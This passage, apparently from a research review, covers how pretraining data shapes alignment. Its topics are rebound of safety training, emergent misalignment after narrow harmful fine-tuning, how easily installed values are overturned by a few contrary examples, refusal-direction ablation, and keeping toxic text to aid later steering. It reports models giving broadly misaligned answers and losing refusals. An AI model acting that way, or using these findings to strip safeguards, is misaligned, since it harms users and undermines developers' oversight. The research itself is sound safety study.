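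$$S(1-S)\left[\left(-S\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\right)+\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,q_i\right]$$

Here a_i is the probability of response i among the aligned responses, b_i is its probability among the misaligned ones, and q_i is its share of the new training data. The last sum is the "driving force", the pull of the new data. The part in round brackets is the "rebound force", which arises because training on new data takes probability away from the model's current responses, and takes the most from those where it is most concentrated.

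Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, and otherwise gives one of 100 equally likely harmful answers. The rebound force is about −0.90 if every refusal uses the same wording, and about −0.09 if the refusals are split equally among ten wordings. When trained on new data that favour neither refusals nor harmful answers, the model with a single wording would therefore start to lose its safety training about ten times as fast.

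Experiments on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters fit this prediction. Huang and colleagues trained them to be safe on four sets of responses, from a fixed template to many styles, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. Among equally safe models, those trained on less varied responses lost their safety faster. Rebound also occurred in the other direction, with models that the researchers had made misaligned recovering within a few steps of training on harmless data.

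That recovery was partly superficial. When the researchers trained the models on the original harmful data again, those that had trained on it for longer the first time became misaligned faster, even though all the models started from about the same measured score. A developer who tests only behaviour could therefore wrongly conclude that harmless fine-tuning has undone an attack.

The rebound force depends on the model's current responses, so a rebound alone doesn't show that pretraining text is pulling the model back. The varied conversations in Tice and colleagues' post-training might explain why they later saw no rebound, but nobody has tested this. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure the two forces directly.

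### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment happens when fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code and it then gave misaligned answers to general messages such as "I am bored".

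Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining corpus gave consistently better results than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The pretraining text had changed the model's default behavior, but fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples could still override that change.

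Pretraining may have more influence on where the misalignment appears. Zhang and colleagues scored the harmlessness of models' answers to two large sets of questions. A pretrained model's scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the scores of the same model after post-training and narrow harmful fine-tuning. That would account for about 9% of the variation between questions. Even this may overstate the effect of pretraining, because some questions leave more room for a harmful answer, whichever model responds.

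Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They first presented it in May as *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*. They use "data-mediated transfer" for the idea that the structure of the data determines how far misalignment spreads. In ordinary language models, misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that asked for the same kind of task, such as tutoring, than to prompts on the same topic.

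Researchers trained a small model on an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers, and arbitrarily labelled one answer as misaligned. They varied how often the misaligned answer appeared in pretraining, trained the model to give the other answer, and then fine-tuned it on the misaligned answer for one task in one topic. As the misaligned share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread of misaligned answers to other topics rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task, but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest.

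Pretraining data can affect how far narrow harmful fine-tuning spreads, at least on tasks a model has learned poorly. But a share of 32.5% is far more than any serious filter would leave, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer removes almost all examples of a behaviour. The misaligned answers also had no harmful meaning, so the experiment can't test whether a model connects one kind of wrongdoing with another.

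### How well installed values last

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model values from the start of pretraining. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of principles, into about 10% of the documents. In 3-billion-parameter models, this reduced the rate of risky choices in moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points compared with inserting the comments only near the end. Filtering out harmful documents did not produce a similar improvement.

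Fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry teaching examples then made every model's values worse, but those with comments from the start still had better values than the others. Refusals were more fragile. On one test, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples prevented most of the damage to both values and refusals.

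Unlike chemistry lessons, an attacker's examples would contradict a model's values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for people who assign ships to trade routes. It then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, but a few contrary examples were enough to reverse its choices.

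Replacing 164 of those decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. The documents had determined its choices only while the examples were consistent with more than one motive.

Rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated also carried over weakly. Even when all the examples favoured the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model without the charter documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the rates were 37% and 26%.

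### The case for keeping some toxic text

Removing bad text from pretraining data can be counterproductive if the developer controls post-training. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce it but also worse at identifying it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of pretraining data choices but didn't eliminate them.

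In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on toxic text could make a model easier to correct. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, as up to 25% of the corpus. The table shows the toxicity of the models' continuations of a set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering shifts a model's activations away from toxicity while it writes.

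| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained with toxic text started out worse but ended up better under every treatment, though only slightly better with supervised fine-tuning. Models trained on less toxic text were therefore harder to align on toxic prompts. With steering, the benefit of toxic text was greatest when about 10% of the text came from 4chan and shrank above that.

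Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in directions that overlap with those for other concepts, so a developer can't suppress toxicity without disturbing those concepts. In a toy model, the overlap between a rare feature and other features fell as the researchers added data about the rare one. In the larger models, adding 4chan to the training corpus let simple classifiers detect toxicity from the activations about one percentage point more accurately on average.

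A clearer representation of toxicity could also help an attacker, who could use it to steer the model toward toxic output. Minder and colleagues found some evidence of a similar risk. When they removed the direction associated with refusals from their models' activations, the models with added comments lost the most resistance to harmful requests.

Other evidence favours suppressing toxic text during training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) identifies the tokens that contribute most to toxic output and reduces their influence. This cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with uncensored models, and up to a factor of three compared with methods such as DPO. The comparison doesn't include models trained on extra toxic text and then strongly steered, so it doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues' result. That result also doesn't apply to every subject. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical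 tokens made it easier to train a model to refuse health questions.

### Whether coverage applies to a disposition

The coverage coefficient compares the probabilities of responses, so it applies to a cruel answer as well as to a chemical procedure. On the first set of questions in Tice and colleagues' test, before post-training, the model with the lowest rate of misaligned choices made them 0.9% of the time, and the unfiltered model made them 44.7% of the time. If these rates were the same on every question in the set, a policy that always chose the misaligned action would have a coefficient of about 110 for the first model and 2 for the second. Both are small enough that someone fine-tuning either model with only a reward signal would see a misaligned choice within a few hundred attempts.

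The theory is less useful for predicting a model's disposition from its pretraining corpus. The filter removed nearly all negative portrayals of AI, but the model trained on the filtered text still chose the misaligned action about 31% of the time. A model can learn about revenge, deceit and ambition from novels, court reports and history, and then apply them to an AI. Even documents about well-behaved AI often describe the bad option before the AI rejects it. The test also supplies both actions, so the model only has to choose between them.

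Minder and colleagues draw on an account in which pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training selects and combines some of them into the assistant. A rough calculation shows why a rare character would then be easy to bring out with examples. Suppose that the odds of a malicious character are p, and that each fine-tuning example is k times as likely to come from that character as from the usual one. By Bayes' rule, the number of examples needed to make the odds even is

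$$n = \frac{\log(1/p)}{\log k}$$

If p is one in a million and k is 10, six examples are enough. Someone training with only a reward, and no examples, would need about a million attempts to see the character once. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation fits the small number of examples needed to remove refusals. It also fits the result with the charter. The 8,028 decisions that suited both motives have a k of 1 and favour neither, so the other 164 could determine which motive the model learned.
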